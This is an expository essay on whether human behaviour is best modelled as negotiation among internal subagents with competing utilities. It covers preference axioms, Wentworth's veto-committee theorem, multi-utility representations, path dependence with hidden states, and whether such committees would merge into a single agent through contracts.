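# Whether human behaviour is well described as negotiation among internal subagents with competing utilities

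## What the hypothesis claims and what it competes with

The subagent hypothesis holds that a person contains several agents with competing goals, and that the person's behaviour results from bargaining among them. A subagent is a part of a person that has its own utility function (a numerical ranking of options) and influences what the person does. Versions of the idea occur in decision theory, economics, psychology and the philosophy of mind. Its main competitor is the more familiar assumption that a person is one agent with one set of preferences, who sometimes acts out of habit, overlooks an option or makes a mistake.

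A consultant must hand in a report in the morning, and at nine in the evening she wants both to finish it and to rest. We can describe her as a single agent who scores each option on progress and rest, then takes the one with the best total, much as someone buying a coat considers both warmth and price. We can also describe her as two agents, one that cares only about the report and one that cares only about rest. Neither can get its way without the other's cooperation, so they settle on an hour of work and then bed. An observer would see the same evening either way, so a compromise alone is poor evidence of bargaining.

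### Basic terms

*Preferences* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a preference is somebody's comparative evaluation. For example, the consultant prefers bed to a film. The menu is the set of options available in one choice, such as work, bed and a film. Logicians write A ≽ B when a person finds A at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. If both hold, she is indifferent between them.

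Preferences are complete if, for every pair of options A and B, the person finds A at least as good as B (A ≽ B), B at least as good as A (B ≽ A), or both. They are incomplete if some pair is unranked, as when someone cannot say how the destruction of the pyramids at Giza compares with the extinction of the giant panda. Leaving two options unranked is different from ranking them equal, which *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) illustrates with pizza. A person who is indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom will swap either for the other if the swap is free, whereas a person who leaves them unranked may refuse both swaps and keep whichever she has.

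A person's preferences can be incomplete for several reasons. She may not have thought enough about the options, and reflection would fill the gap in exactly one way. Such a gap doesn't support the subagent hypothesis, because there was a complete ranking for her to find. In other cases, reflection could fill the gap in more than one way, or could not fill it at all because she cannot compare the options' advantages on a common scale. These gaps are more compatible with the idea that no single ranking underlies her choices.

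Preferences are transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C. Someone with transitive preferences who likes bed at least as much as work, and work at least as much as a film, also likes bed at least as much as a film. The usual argument for transitivity, which philosophers call the money pump argument, concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A, pays to exchange it for C, pays to exchange C for B, and pays once more to exchange B for A. She now owns the stamp she started with and is thirty cents poorer.

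A utility function assigns a number to each option so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B (A ≻ B). Bed might get 3, work 2 and a film 1. If only the order matters, 30, 7 and 1 would do equally well. Preferences have a utility function only if they are complete and transitive. If considerations are to be added up, the sizes of the differences between the numbers must matter too. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derived such numbers from people's preferences among gambles.

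Path dependence means that a person's choice depends on how she reached her present situation, as well as on the situation itself. In Wentworth's example, a traveller prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if he has just come from Philadelphia.

### Several agents, each with a utility function, that negotiate

The hypothesis is that the mind contains several subagents, that each has its own stable utility function, and that they negotiate. A theory of the mind can include some of these claims and contradict the others.

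An old argument supports the claim that a person contains several subagents. In Book IV of the *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Socrates observes that some people are thirsty and yet refuse to drink. He argues that one thing cannot act in opposite ways toward the same object, with the same part of itself, at the same time. An archer who seems to push the bow away and draw it closer is using a different hand for each. So there must be something in the soul that urges the thirsty man to drink and something else that forbids it. If the principle is right, two different things are at work in him, but it does not follow that either is an agent. Wind and current can push a boat in opposite directions without being agents. The thirsty man may be a single agent for whom the water has a good feature and a bad one.

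That is why the second claim matters. A subagent needs a stable ranking of options. If the consultant works on Monday and rests on Tuesday, anyone can say that her industrious side was in charge on Monday and her lazy side on Tuesday. This explains nothing unless the same two subagents, with the same utilities, must also account for what she does on Wednesday.

Some well-known theories of a mind with many parts do not include this second claim. In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky proposes that a mind consists of many small processes, which he calls agents, each "mindless by itself". In *Examining the Society of Mind*, Singh compares such an agent to a simple subroutine in a computer program and warns against picturing Minsky's societies as much like human communities. An agent that simple need not rank anything, so Minsky's agents are not in general subagents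 in the hypothesis's sense.

The third claim is that the subagents negotiate, which involves more than weighing one wish against another. Negotiators can hold out, trade concessions, and keep or break deals. Suppose the consultant's options have the following values for two subagents, one that cares about the report and one that cares about rest.

| Option | Report subagent | Rest subagent | Sum |
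|---|---|---|---|
| Work until two in the morning | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Work for an hour, then bed | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Bed at once | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A single agent who adds the two columns chooses the hour of work. Two negotiators may choose it too, but their choice also depends on what happens if they fail to agree. If deadlock means an evening of scrolling on her phone, worth 0 to the report subagent and 2 to the rest subagent, both do better with the hour of work and can accept it. If she is already in bed and deadlock means staying there, the rest subagent has 10 and would fall to 6 by agreeing, so it refuses and she stays in bed. The single agent would get up, unless getting up itself reduced her utility.

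A deal between the subagents might still get her out of bed. The report subagent could offer a free Saturday in exchange for an hour of work tonight, if the rest subagent had reason to trust the offer. The psychologist George Ainslie built a theory of self-control on roughly this kind of bargain, between a person's present and future selves.

Conflict between parts can also end without any bargain. In *Conflict*, another section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky imagines a child in whom an agent called Builder wants to make a tower of blocks higher while an agent called Wrecker wants to smash it. Both serve a higher agent, Play-with-Blocks. A long dispute weakens Play-with-Blocks against rivals such as Play-with-Dolls, and if it continues, it weakens Play as a whole, until Eat or Sleep may seize control. Builder and Wrecker lose their influence without conceding anything to each other. A *Glossary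 of Terms* taken from the book lists this as the principle of non-compromise. Minsky does write in *One Self or Many?* that "We carry on negotiations in our head", but there he is describing how conflict feels, whereas the mechanism he proposes in the tower example is a takeover by other agents.

### The as-if reading and the mechanism reading

The claim that a person is a committee can mean two things. On the as-if reading, people choose as a committee of subagents would, whatever process in the brain produces their choices. On the mechanism reading, the brain contains separate parts that pursue their own goals and bargain with each other.

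Choices are the right evidence for the as-if reading. An experimenter can offer people many menus, bring them to the same menu by different routes, and look for a pattern that a committee could produce but a single utility function could not. Showing that a committee fits the data is not enough. Wentworth argues that a committee whose members can each veto a change can reproduce any preferences that contain no cycle, which covers a great many patterns of choice, including all those of an agent with one utility function.

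The mechanism reading needs evidence from inside the person, because very different mechanisms can produce the same choices. Someone who leaves two options unranked because she lacks the information or time to compare them may behave exactly like someone whose subagents are deadlocked. Recordings of brain activity, the effects of brain injury or surgery, and patients' reports of inner parts bear on the question more directly than choices do, though a report of how conflict feels is weaker evidence about what causes it.

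Wentworth describes a possible decisive test, in which a future AI system takes a full map of the connections in a human brain and calculates from it the preferences that the brain embodies. The calculation could find one general optimiser with one approximate utility function, or several optimisers with different utility functions that negotiate with each other. He would bet that the second picture is much closer to reality, though he thinks probably neither is complete. No one can yet carry out this calculation.

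In *You are both one self and many selves*, Luke Roelofs distinguishes a persona, which emerges from mental processes, from the substrate that underpins it. He argues that several personas can be in conflict while the substrate in which they conflict remains unified. If he is right, researchers would have to look for subagents at the level of personas, and failing to find a separate brain region for each subagent would not settle whether a person has more than one.

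### The rival accounts

The single-utility account keeps one utility function and adds noise, habit, switching costs or limited attention. It can easily explain why the consultant stays in bed. The hour of work is worth 12 to her and bed is worth 10, so any switching cost above 2 will keep her there. If she gets up on some nights but not others, her judgement of the two similar values may fluctuate. If she never considers stopping after an hour, limited attention may be the reason.

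A small change to the single-utility model can also account for choices that look like incomplete preferences. Suppose a person prefers A to B only when u(A) − u(B) > δ, where δ is the smallest difference she can notice. Two options whose utilities differ by less than δ will seem unranked, although each has an exact utility. This account has the advantage of needing no extra agents, but it shares a risk with the subagent hypothesis, since a theorist who can pick a new δ for every choice can fit any behaviour.

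A more detailed version builds the one utility function out of many attributes. An architect's client might rate designs for cost, sustainability, beauty and fire safety, and then add up the ratings:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Here each u is the rating on one attribute and each w is its weight. Calling each attribute a subagent, and the set of them a committee, would not change her behaviour. The calculation involves no refused offers, and the total does not depend on what would happen in a deadlock. A committee that always maximised a fixed weighted sum would therefore be equivalent to a single agent, and the subagent hypothesis differs from the single-agent account only where the members follow some other rule.

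Adding up the values of attributes requires that the value of one not depend on the level of another, but the consultant may well enjoy her rest more once the report is done. Combining rankings instead of numbers fails in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause showed that no rule can satisfy four plausible conditions and always turn a person's rankings by aspect into a complete and transitive overall ranking. Many people weigh the aspects intuitively instead, which is practical but does little to keep their choices consistent. Some authors hold that people construct an overall preference only when asked for it. On any of these views, a person can choose incoherently without containing more than one agent.

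According to the last rival hypothesis, the mind has many parts, but they are not agents. Much of what people do comes from habits and reflexes that run side by side. The consultant may reach for her phone whenever she sits at her desk because the desk triggers the movement. Such a habit can disrupt her plans as persistently as a subagent could, but it has no ranking of outcomes and cannot trade a concession tonight for a favour on Saturday. It may also persist after the phone has stopped giving her anything she wants, whereas a subagent that gained nothing from the phone would have no reason to keep pushing for it.

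### Ancestry

Plato divides the soul into reason, spirit and appetite. He separates spirit from appetite because anger can fight desire, as when Leontius struggles against his desire to look at corpses, gives in, and curses his own eyes. Scholars disagree about how far these parts resemble agents. Bobonich argues in *Agency in Plato's Republic* that even appetite can reason about means and ends, while Brown stresses in *The Unity of the Soul in Plato's Republic* that the soul is one thing as well as many. On either reading, Plato would resolve inner conflict by having reason rule with spirit as its ally, rather than by bargaining. Minsky's 1986 book gave the mind far more parts and made them far simpler. At about the same time, Jon Elster's collection *The Multiple Self* (1985) brought together philosophers, psychologists and economists, including Ainslie, to ask whether tools for studying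 conflict between people also work for conflict within one person. Wentworth arrived at the hypothesis in 2019 from the mathematics of preference. He began with financial markets, which are hard to exploit but in general have no utility function of their own. Human behaviour looks highly path-dependent, as markets do, and he proposed that in most situations it approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximisers.

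## How a committee with vetoes represents path-dependent preferences

The mathematical argument for the subagent hypothesis comes from *Why Subagents?* and begins with a person choosing among four pizzas: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings. She prefers any of the others to plain cheese, and both toppings to either alone. If she has pepperoni or mushroom, she won't trade it for the other.

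No utility function over these four pizzas describes her preferences. If either mushroom or pepperoni had the higher utility, she would trade the other for it, but she makes neither trade. If the two had equal utility, adding a penny to either would make it the better option, so she would trade pepperoni for mushroom plus a penny. Someone who leaves the two unranked may refuse that trade as well.

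We can still number the pizzas so that she never trades for a lower number: 0 for cheese, 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 3 for both. Wentworth calls such a numbering a weak utility function. It matches her preference in every pair she ranks, but it puts mushroom above pepperoni arbitrarily, since swapping the 1 and the 2 would fit her choices equally well. He objects that this treats her as having an undiscovered preference between the two, when she may simply prefer to keep whichever one she has.

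He replaces the numbering with a veto committee, a group of subagents that makes a change only if it leaves no member worse off. One member gets utility 1 from any pizza with pepperoni and 0 from any pizza without it. The other gets 1 from any pizza with mushrooms and 0 from the rest. The brackets in the table show the pepperoni member's utility first, then the mushroom member's.

| She has | Offered cheese (0, 0) | Offered pepperoni (1, 0) | Offered mushroom (0, 1) | Offered both (1, 1) |
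|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese (0, 0) | – | accept | accept | accept |
| Pepperoni (1, 0) | refuse | – | refuse | accept |
| Mushroom (0, 1) | refuse | refuse | – | accept |
| Both (1, 1) | refuse | refuse | refuse | – |

Of the twelve possible trades, the committee accepts the same five that she does. When she has pepperoni and someone offers mushroom, the trade would lower the pepperoni member's utility from 1 to 0, so that member vetoes it. The mushroom member vetoes the reverse trade. Nobody can lead this committee through a circle of trades, the way the dealer led the stamp collector, because every trade it accepts raises at least one member's utility and lowers nobody's.

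### From four pizzas to any finite set

Wentworth extends this to any preferences over finitely many options, as long as they contain no cycles. Each option can be drawn as a point, with an arrow from X to Y if the person would trade X for Y. Having no cycles means that no route along the arrows leads back to its start. The person counts as preferring Y to X whenever some route leads from X to Y.

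Now take two options, X and Y, that she leaves unranked, and add an arrow from X to Y. This can't create a loop, because a loop would need an existing route from Y to X, and then she would have ranked the pair. We can arrange any graph without loops in a line so that all its arrows point forward, which gives us a complete ranking for one committee member. Adding the opposite arrow instead gives us a second member who also agrees with all her preferences but ranks X and Y the other way round. If we do this for every unranked pair, all the members agree on the pairs she ranks, and at least two disagree on each pair she doesn't.

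A veto committee cannot represent every set of preferences that lacks cycles. A person might trade A for B, and B for C, but refuse to trade A directly for C. Her trades contain no cycle, yet no veto committee over these three options can make them. If no member loses by going from A to B, or from B to C, then no member loses by going from A to C, so the committee must accept the direct trade. Wentworth avoids the problem by counting an indirect route from A to C as a preference for C over A. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) states explicitly that unanimity among utility functions can represent incomplete preferences only if those preferences are transitive.

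The construction above usually produces more members than necessary. The order dimension of a set of incomplete preferences is the smallest number of complete rankings whose unanimous agreement reproduces them. For the four pizzas it is 2. A slightly larger example needs three members. Take the toppings pepperoni, mushroom and olive, and the six pizzas that have one or two of them. The eater trades a pizza with one topping for any pizza that keeps it and adds another, and leaves all other pairs unranked. Her graph has six arrows:

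- from pepperoni to pepperoni-and-mushroom and to pepperoni-and-olive
- from mushroom to pepperoni-and-mushroom and to mushroom-and-olive
- from olive to pepperoni-and-olive and to mushroom-and-olive

A committee with one member for each topping reproduces these preferences, and no smaller committee can. She refuses to trade pepperoni for mushroom-and-olive, so some member must rank pepperoni above mushroom-and-olive. That member also ranks pepperoni-and-olive at least as high as pepperoni, and mushroom-and-olive at least as high as mushroom. It therefore ranks pepperoni-and-olive above mushroom and, by the same reasoning, pepperoni-and-mushroom above olive. This means it will not veto trading mushroom for pepperoni-and-olive or olive for pepperoni-and-mushroom, both of which she also refuses. Each of the three refusals therefore needs its own member.

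Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller defined order dimension in 1941, long before anyone applied it to subagents. They counted complete rankings without ties. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) instead counts utility functions, which can give two options the same number, and notes the difference. With finitely many options and no indifference, the two counts agree because we can break ties in one member's ranking using the other members' rankings.

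### Adding uncertainty

The argument so far assumes that outcomes are certain. Wentworth conjectures that a committee could also represent a system that faces uncertainty and cannot be exploited, but leaves this as an open problem. Economists had already solved a related problem, starting from axioms about gambles.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, kept most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory but dropped completeness, which he considered perhaps its most questionable axiom, both as a description of people and as a requirement of rationality. In his example, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the lottery if the chances are reversed. The person will not name the exact chance at which the two would be equally good. Aumann showed that such a person still has a utility function in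 a weaker sense: if the person prefers x to y, then u(x) > u(y), but the converse need not hold. Wentworth's weak utility function has the same one-way relation to preference.

A whole set of utility functions can describe the preferences exactly. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that, under suitable conditions, there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

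p ≽ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

Here E_p[u] is the average utility of the outcomes of p, weighted by their probabilities. The preferences must be transitive and satisfy the independence axiom, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes how the two compare. They must also be continuous, so that small changes in the probabilities do not produce sudden jumps. Dubra and colleagues prove the theorem for outcomes that form a compact metric space, which includes any finite set, and show that the set U is essentially unique.

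A committee of two can represent the cocoa drinker's preferences. Both members assign coffee a utility of 0 and tea a utility of 1, but one assigns cocoa 0.4 and the other 0.6. A lottery with a 25% chance of tea and a 75% chance of coffee is worth 0.25 to each member, so both prefer cocoa. If the chance of tea rises to 75%, both prefer the lottery. Between 40% and 60% they disagree, and he leaves the options unranked.

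These members hardly compete, since both like tea best and coffee least and differ only about how far cocoa lies between the two. Their utilities could also describe one person who has not decided how much he likes cocoa. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, describes the set U this way, as the possible future tastes or risk attitudes of a decision maker who is unsure of them. He also notes that a real group's preferences can have the same form, since a policy makes nobody worse off when every member's utility is at least as high under it. The theorem therefore does not show whether the preferences belong to an undecided person or a divided group.

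Dubra and colleagues' result also leaves part of Wentworth's conjecture open. It assumes independence, whereas Wentworth hopes to derive a committee from the fact that a system doesn't waste resources. Its lotteries have known probabilities, so the members can differ in what they want but not in what they think is likely to happen. Extending the result to infinitely many outcomes depends on technical choices. Leonetti considers lotteries that each have finitely many possible prizes, and proves that the representation always exists if the outcomes can be listed one by one but may not exist, under the same notion of continuity, if they cannot.

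### Path dependence and hidden state

A person who keeps whichever pizza she has is path-dependent in a simple way, since her choice depends on where she starts. Wentworth wants to cover cases in which the present situation is the same and only the past differs, such as the traveller who prefers New York to Boston only when he has come from Washington. A graph with a single point for New York would need arrows in both directions between the cities, which is a cycle.

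Wentworth removes the cycle by adding a hidden state, an internal variable that an observer does not see and that changes what the traveller chooses. He splits New York into "New York, having come from Washington" and "New York, having come from Philadelphia", and we can split Boston in the same way. The four full states have two arrows between them, one for each starting point. There is no route between a state that begins in Washington and one that begins in Philadelphia, because the traveller can no longer change where he came from. A committee of two can then represent his preferences:

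| Full state | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, from Washington | 0 | 2 |
| New York, from Washington | 1 | 3 |
| New York, from Philadelphia | 2 | 0 |
| Boston, from Philadelphia | 3 | 1 |

Moving from Boston to New York raises both utilities after a journey from Washington, and moving from New York to Boston raises both after a journey from Philadelphia. In every other comparison, one member's utility rises and the other's falls. The same method works for any path-dependent choices. Whenever two histories lead to different preferences in what looks like one situation, one can split that situation in two, and repeat until the preferences depend only on the full state.

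His main example of a system with hidden state is a financial market, where the hidden state is the distribution of wealth among traders. Suppose there are two traders and one share costs $1. Ann always keeps half her wealth in shares and half in cash, while Ben keeps everything in shares. If each has $100, together they hold 150 shares and $50. If earlier trading has left Ann with $150 and Ben with $50, they hold 125 shares and $75. An outsider sees the same price and the same total wealth of $200 in both cases, yet the market's preferred portfolio is different. The market has no preference between the two distributions, because whichever trader would lose wealth in a switch would never agree to it.

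Economists say such a market has no representative agent, meaning that no single trader with one utility function would behave as the whole market does. Wentworth says this is true of markets in general but gives no proof in the essay. A commenter on *Why Subagents?* searched the economics literature for a proof and reported finding no result general enough to settle the question.

### From markets to people

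The usual argument that people approximately maximise utility starts from the claim that natural selection should remove cyclic preferences, because an animal that wasted resources going round in circles would lose food and energy to competitors that did not. If the remaining preferences are also complete and depend only on the present situation, a utility function can represent them. Wentworth replies that selection acts against waste but has no particular tendency to act against path dependence. Human behaviour looks path-dependent to him, an impression that experiments can test. He therefore keeps the argument against cycles, drops the assumption of path independence, and arrives at the committee model.

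Selection against preference cycles does not establish that people have none. Even if they have none, the theorem shows only that some committee would make the same choices, which supports the as-if reading but does not identify the mechanism. Path dependence can also have ordinary causes, such as learning. One commenter imagines an eater who tires of each topping as soon as he has tried it and then prefers any topping he has not yet had. Wentworth answers that a committee could represent him, using hidden states that record his current topping and all the toppings he has tried, but that the right model is a single agent who learns something about each topping by eating it. If learning explains much of the path dependence in people's lives, that path dependence is much weaker evidence for subagents.

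Wentworth has since changed his mind about whether such committees are stable. In *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell, he argues that the members would tend to make agreements that fill the gaps in their preferences.

### One utility function over histories

Once the situations are split by where the traveller came from, a single utility function can predict every choice he makes, just as the committee can. The function assigns New York 1 and Boston 0 if he came from Washington, and Boston 1 and New York 0 if he came from Philadelphia. It ranks some states that the committee leaves unranked, but he never gets to choose between those. The two committee members agree about which city is better after either journey. They disagree only about whether it is better to have come from Washington or from Philadelphia, which he can no longer change, so their disagreement never affects his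 choices.

A single utility function can also explain the pizza eater's choices. Suppose cheese is worth 0, pepperoni 2, mushroom 2 and both 4, and every trade subtracts 1. She trades cheese for pepperoni because 2 − 1 is more than 0, and pepperoni for both because 4 − 1 is more than 2. She keeps pepperoni when offered mushroom because 2 − 1 is less than 2. All twelve decisions match the committee's. To tell the explanations apart, someone would have to offer her mushroom plus something else she values in exchange for pepperoni. If each trade subtracts a fixed amount, she will accept when the bonus is large enough. A committee member who cares only about pepperoni would refuse any bonus, but one who also cared about money would accept a large enough sum.

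Another commenter asked why a theory should leave hidden states out of the options, since the line between internal and external may reflect only what we can observe. Wentworth answered that a variable is internal when the system cannot choose its value, because the variable is part of the machinery that does the choosing, whether or not we can observe it. For example, anyone could look up how wealth is distributed in a market, but nobody can offer the market a different distribution as a trade.

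This answer works well for markets but less clearly for people. A person can often influence the internal variables that will shape her next choice, for example by sleeping on a decision, eating before shopping, or avoiding a friend who always talks her into things. If she has preferences about the mood in which she decides, her mood is among her options, and including it in her utility function is not artificial.

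### Choices made from scratch

The veto rule compares a change with what a person already has. Suppose the pizza eater has cheese and a waiter offers her pepperoni or mushroom, but not both. Each is better for one member and no worse for the other, so the committee approves both, and the rule can't choose between them. The same problem arises if she has no pizza and must pick one. A commenter on the essay also asks when she comes to have the pepperoni, since the committee will refuse to exchange it for mushroom once she does. It could be when the waiter writes down the order, when the plate arrives, or only at the first bite.

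Wentworth accepts that the preferences do not determine such a choice and says that it depends on the system's internal structure. He argues that this does little harm in a market. If an outsider offers $5,000 for five shares, any of several traders could sell them, and the money could be divided in many ways. The offer goes through if at least one of these arrangements leaves no trader worse off. The theory does not determine which arrangement the traders will adopt, but all of them look the same from outside, and the difference appears only in later trades.

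A person choosing dinner, however, can easily see the difference between pepperoni and mushroom. People make many choices from a menu before they own any of the options, and experimenters often study such choices. Another commenter suggested that when the members are deadlocked, a person decides at random or by habit. That may be true, but a subagent theory that adds a random or habitual tie-breaker uses the same additions as the single-utility account. Voting or bargaining could settle the choice without these additions, but using either in place of vetoes would mean giving up the veto theorem.

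### What the veto does

The pizza committee's behaviour depends much more on its decision rule than on its members. A commenter showed this by keeping the two members and their utilities but letting them retaliate. Suppose only the mushroom member can sabotage the other, by taking pepperoni off the pizza. The eater then moves from pepperoni to cheese, from cheese to mushroom, and from mushroom to both, following a complete ranking with pepperoni last. The commenter compares this with someone whose neglected wish for friendship wrecks her work until she burns out and turns to her friends. If instead whichever member gets its way becomes weaker, so that the other takes over, the eater alternates endlessly between pepperoni and mushroom.

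So the same two subagents can produce incomplete preferences, a complete ranking or a cycle, depending on how they interact. Incomplete preferences without cycles are therefore evidence for a veto rule rather than for subagents as such. The rule also doesn't require subagents. Leonetti mentions a car buyer who considers price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. If she switches only to a car that is no worse on any of the four, she behaves like a veto committee, even though she is one cautious person using a checklist.

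Wentworth agrees that the system's behaviour depends mostly on how its subagents interact. He points out that a system can follow the veto rule without looking like a committee that votes. In a market, every trader can refuse a trade, but each cares only about his own holdings and has no reason to object when others change theirs. He suggests that a person's subagents can usually veto only the decisions that affect what they care about. He thinks this describes people well when someone asks them to trade one sacred value against another, such as lives against natural beauty.

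A committee also avoids deadlock if each member cares about only some decisions. If ten members each had a stake in every decision, and each had an even chance of being made worse off by any given change, the committee would approve about one change in a thousand. Members who are indifferent to most changes do not block them, and the theorem still applies because indifference is part of their utility functions. One commenter proposes a looser version, in which a subagent has a veto over a particular decision only if it is strong enough to block it. This version fits the theorem less well. If the subagents' strength varies from one occasion to the next, there may be no fixed committee, unless the theory treats strength as another hidden state and explains how it changes.

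### How many members it would take

The theorem guarantees that a committee exists, but the committee may have to be large. With infinitely many options, the order dimension can be infinite. Even a finite set of options can require a large committee. If the three-topping example is extended to a thousand toppings, and the menu contains only the pizzas with exactly one topping and those with all but one, the same argument shows that these 2,000 pizzas need a committee of 1,000.

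A commenter on *Why Subagents?* objects that this could require too many subagents. A million yes-or-no facts about the world allow 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states. If the order dimension grew faster than the logarithm of the number of states, a person would need more subagents than there are facts to care about. The commenter cites a mathematical result that, for preferences drawn at random, the order dimension grows roughly as the square root of that logarithm, so a million facts would still require about a thousand subagents. The commenter concludes that such a committee could physically exist but makes little sense as a model of a person.

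Human preferences are structured rather than random, though, which can greatly reduce the number of members needed. Two members can represent someone who cares only about saving lives and preserving beauty, even though she may leave any number of outcomes unranked, each with a few more lives and a little less beauty than the last. A second commenter argues that people's values follow the categories they use to understand the world. Nobody cares whether an object is "grue", meaning green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. If people judge outcomes by a few dozen categories, a few dozen members might be enough.

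This reply is plausible, but it changes what the hypothesis has to explain, because the small number of members now depends on an assumption about human values and not on the theorem. Path dependence makes that assumption harder to satisfy, since every relevant difference in history creates new full states. If the eater goes off each topping he tries, ten toppings give 5,120 combinations of the current topping and the set he has tried. Wentworth did not know how many members this case would require.

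### How much the committee rules out

One commenter worried that if some committee fits almost any behaviour, finding one tells us little, and that people who speak of subagents usually mean something more substantial than preferences with gaps. Wentworth replied that the ban on cycles is a serious restriction, and compared it with a property of electric fields. Moving an electron between two points in an electric field takes the same energy along every path, which is not true of most fields one could write down.

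Suppose that for each pair of options a person prefers one, prefers the other, or keeps whichever she has. Four options make six pairs, which gives 729 possible patterns of preference. Of these, 24 fit a single ranking without ties, and 219, about nine times as many, fit a veto committee. The other 510 would refute the committee model. With ten options, only about two patterns in a billion fit any veto committee. Wentworth is right that the restriction is severe, as long as the options stay fixed.

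A committee with vetoes can fit any behaviour if the theorist can add hidden states after seeing the choices. The stamp collector who paid thirty cents to end up with the stamp she started with seems to refute both a single utility function and a veto committee. But the theorist could split "has stamp A" into "has stamp A, before the trades" and "has stamp A, after the trades", so that she no longer returns to her starting state. With enough splitting, no behaviour contains a cycle. Utility functions over whole histories have the same weakness. Either account can be tested only if the theorist specifies in advance which features of the past matter, and for how long.

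*Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) shows that if preferences over lotteries satisfy independence, a kind of committee can represent them even when they are not transitive, complete or continuous. In Leonetti's version, the utility functions form groups, and a person finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q if every group contains at least one function that ranks p at least as high as q. Such preferences can contain cycles. The claim that a person chooses like some committee is therefore nearly empty, and only a claim that specifies the committee and its rule can turn out to be false.

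Wentworth also gives an evolutionary reason to think that the committee might be real. He argues that most mechanisms not built from subagents would waste resources in cycles, and that a small mutation would usually make even a good one wasteful. A mechanism built from subagents would stay free of cycles while evolution adjusted its members, so evolution could improve it step by step. He therefore conjectures that committee-like behaviour will rarely evolve without a committee inside. The conjecture assumes that each member already has a stable utility function and that the veto survives every mutation. If members can sabotage each other or lose strength after a victory, as in the pizza variants, a mechanism built from subagents can also waste resources.

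## Whether conflicting parts would merge into one agent

A committee whose members each have a veto never pays to end up back where it started, but it can pass up changes that would leave every member better off. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argue that members who foresaw this would make agreements until the committee acted on a single utility function. They credit the argument to Nate Soares, who raised it against Wentworth's account of markets, and they present it as a sketch that others could make rigorous.

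### The contract

John and David have to share a pizza. They start with plain cheese, and three times someone offers to swap it for a randomly chosen pizza. They accept only if both prefer the new one.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, because his utility would fall from 2 to 1, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, because his would fall from 3 to 2. So they never go from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would be better off with pepperoni.

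Before any offers arrive, they could agree that John will give up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy and David will give up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they would then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. This could still be a bad deal for one of them. If pepperoni were offered much more often than anchovy, David would lose many anchovy pizzas and gain few.

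Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw when the two men sign. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. The table gives the chance of ending with each pizza if both men keep their vetoes, if both give up the two vetoes for certain, and if John gives up his for certain but David gives up his with probability 2/3.

| Final pizza | Vetoes kept | Both give up | David gives up with probability 2/3 |
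|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4/64 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Anchovy | 9/64 | 7/64 | 9/64 |
| Pepperoni | 14/64 | 19/64 | 17/64 |
| Sausage | 37/64 | 37/64 | 37/64 |

If both give up their vetoes for certain, John's average utility rises by 7/64 and David's by only 1/64. David would lose if he valued anchovy at 3.8 instead of 3. The random draw keeps the chance of anchovy at 9/64 and only moves 3/64 of the probability from mushroom to pepperoni. Both men gain from that, whatever the size of the gaps between their utilities.

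The same method works whenever a system prefers some option B to A and leaves a third option, C, unranked against both. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete. Accepting trades from A to C more often makes C more common, and accepting trades from C to B more often makes C less common. The members can therefore accept one of these trades with probability 1 and adjust the probability of accepting the other until C is as common as before. The only net change is then a shift from A to B.

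If no three options stand in this relation, we can give unranked options the same number and get a utility function. An agent with this function may still refuse to swap two options of equal utility unless someone adds a small bonus. The eater with four pizzas in the last section has no such triple, so she would gain nothing from a contract. Adding a penny to the mushroom pizza can create a triple, since she prefers mushroom plus a penny to mushroom alone and may rank pepperoni against neither.

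### What the deal requires

The contract has to be enforceable. Suppose John and David have mushroom pizza and the last offer is to swap it for anchovy. John has promised to accept, but doing so now would lower his utility by 1 and bring him nothing in return, so he will use his veto if he still can. If David expects this, he has no reason to give up his own veto. Two people can ask a court to enforce their agreement, but the parts of one person would need a substitute, such as a personal rule that she is afraid to break even once.

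The members also need similar expectations about future offers. If David expects many offers of pepperoni and few of anchovy, while John expects the opposite, each expects to lose more from the deal than he gains, and there may be no set of probabilities that both would accept. Wentworth and Lorell point out that people who disagree about the future can also bet against or insure each other, which might make a deal possible.

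Finally, John and David must consider the whole series of trades when they sign, even though they consider only the next trade when they vote. This inconsistency makes sense if something else, such as evolution or a designer, sets the preferences in advance. If the members also think ahead while trading, they may value a pizza for what they can exchange it for. Mushroom would be worth having if vegetarians often offered sausage for it, but less so as fewer offers remained. A fixed ranking would then not be enough, so the members would need to agree on a policy that adapts to circumstances.

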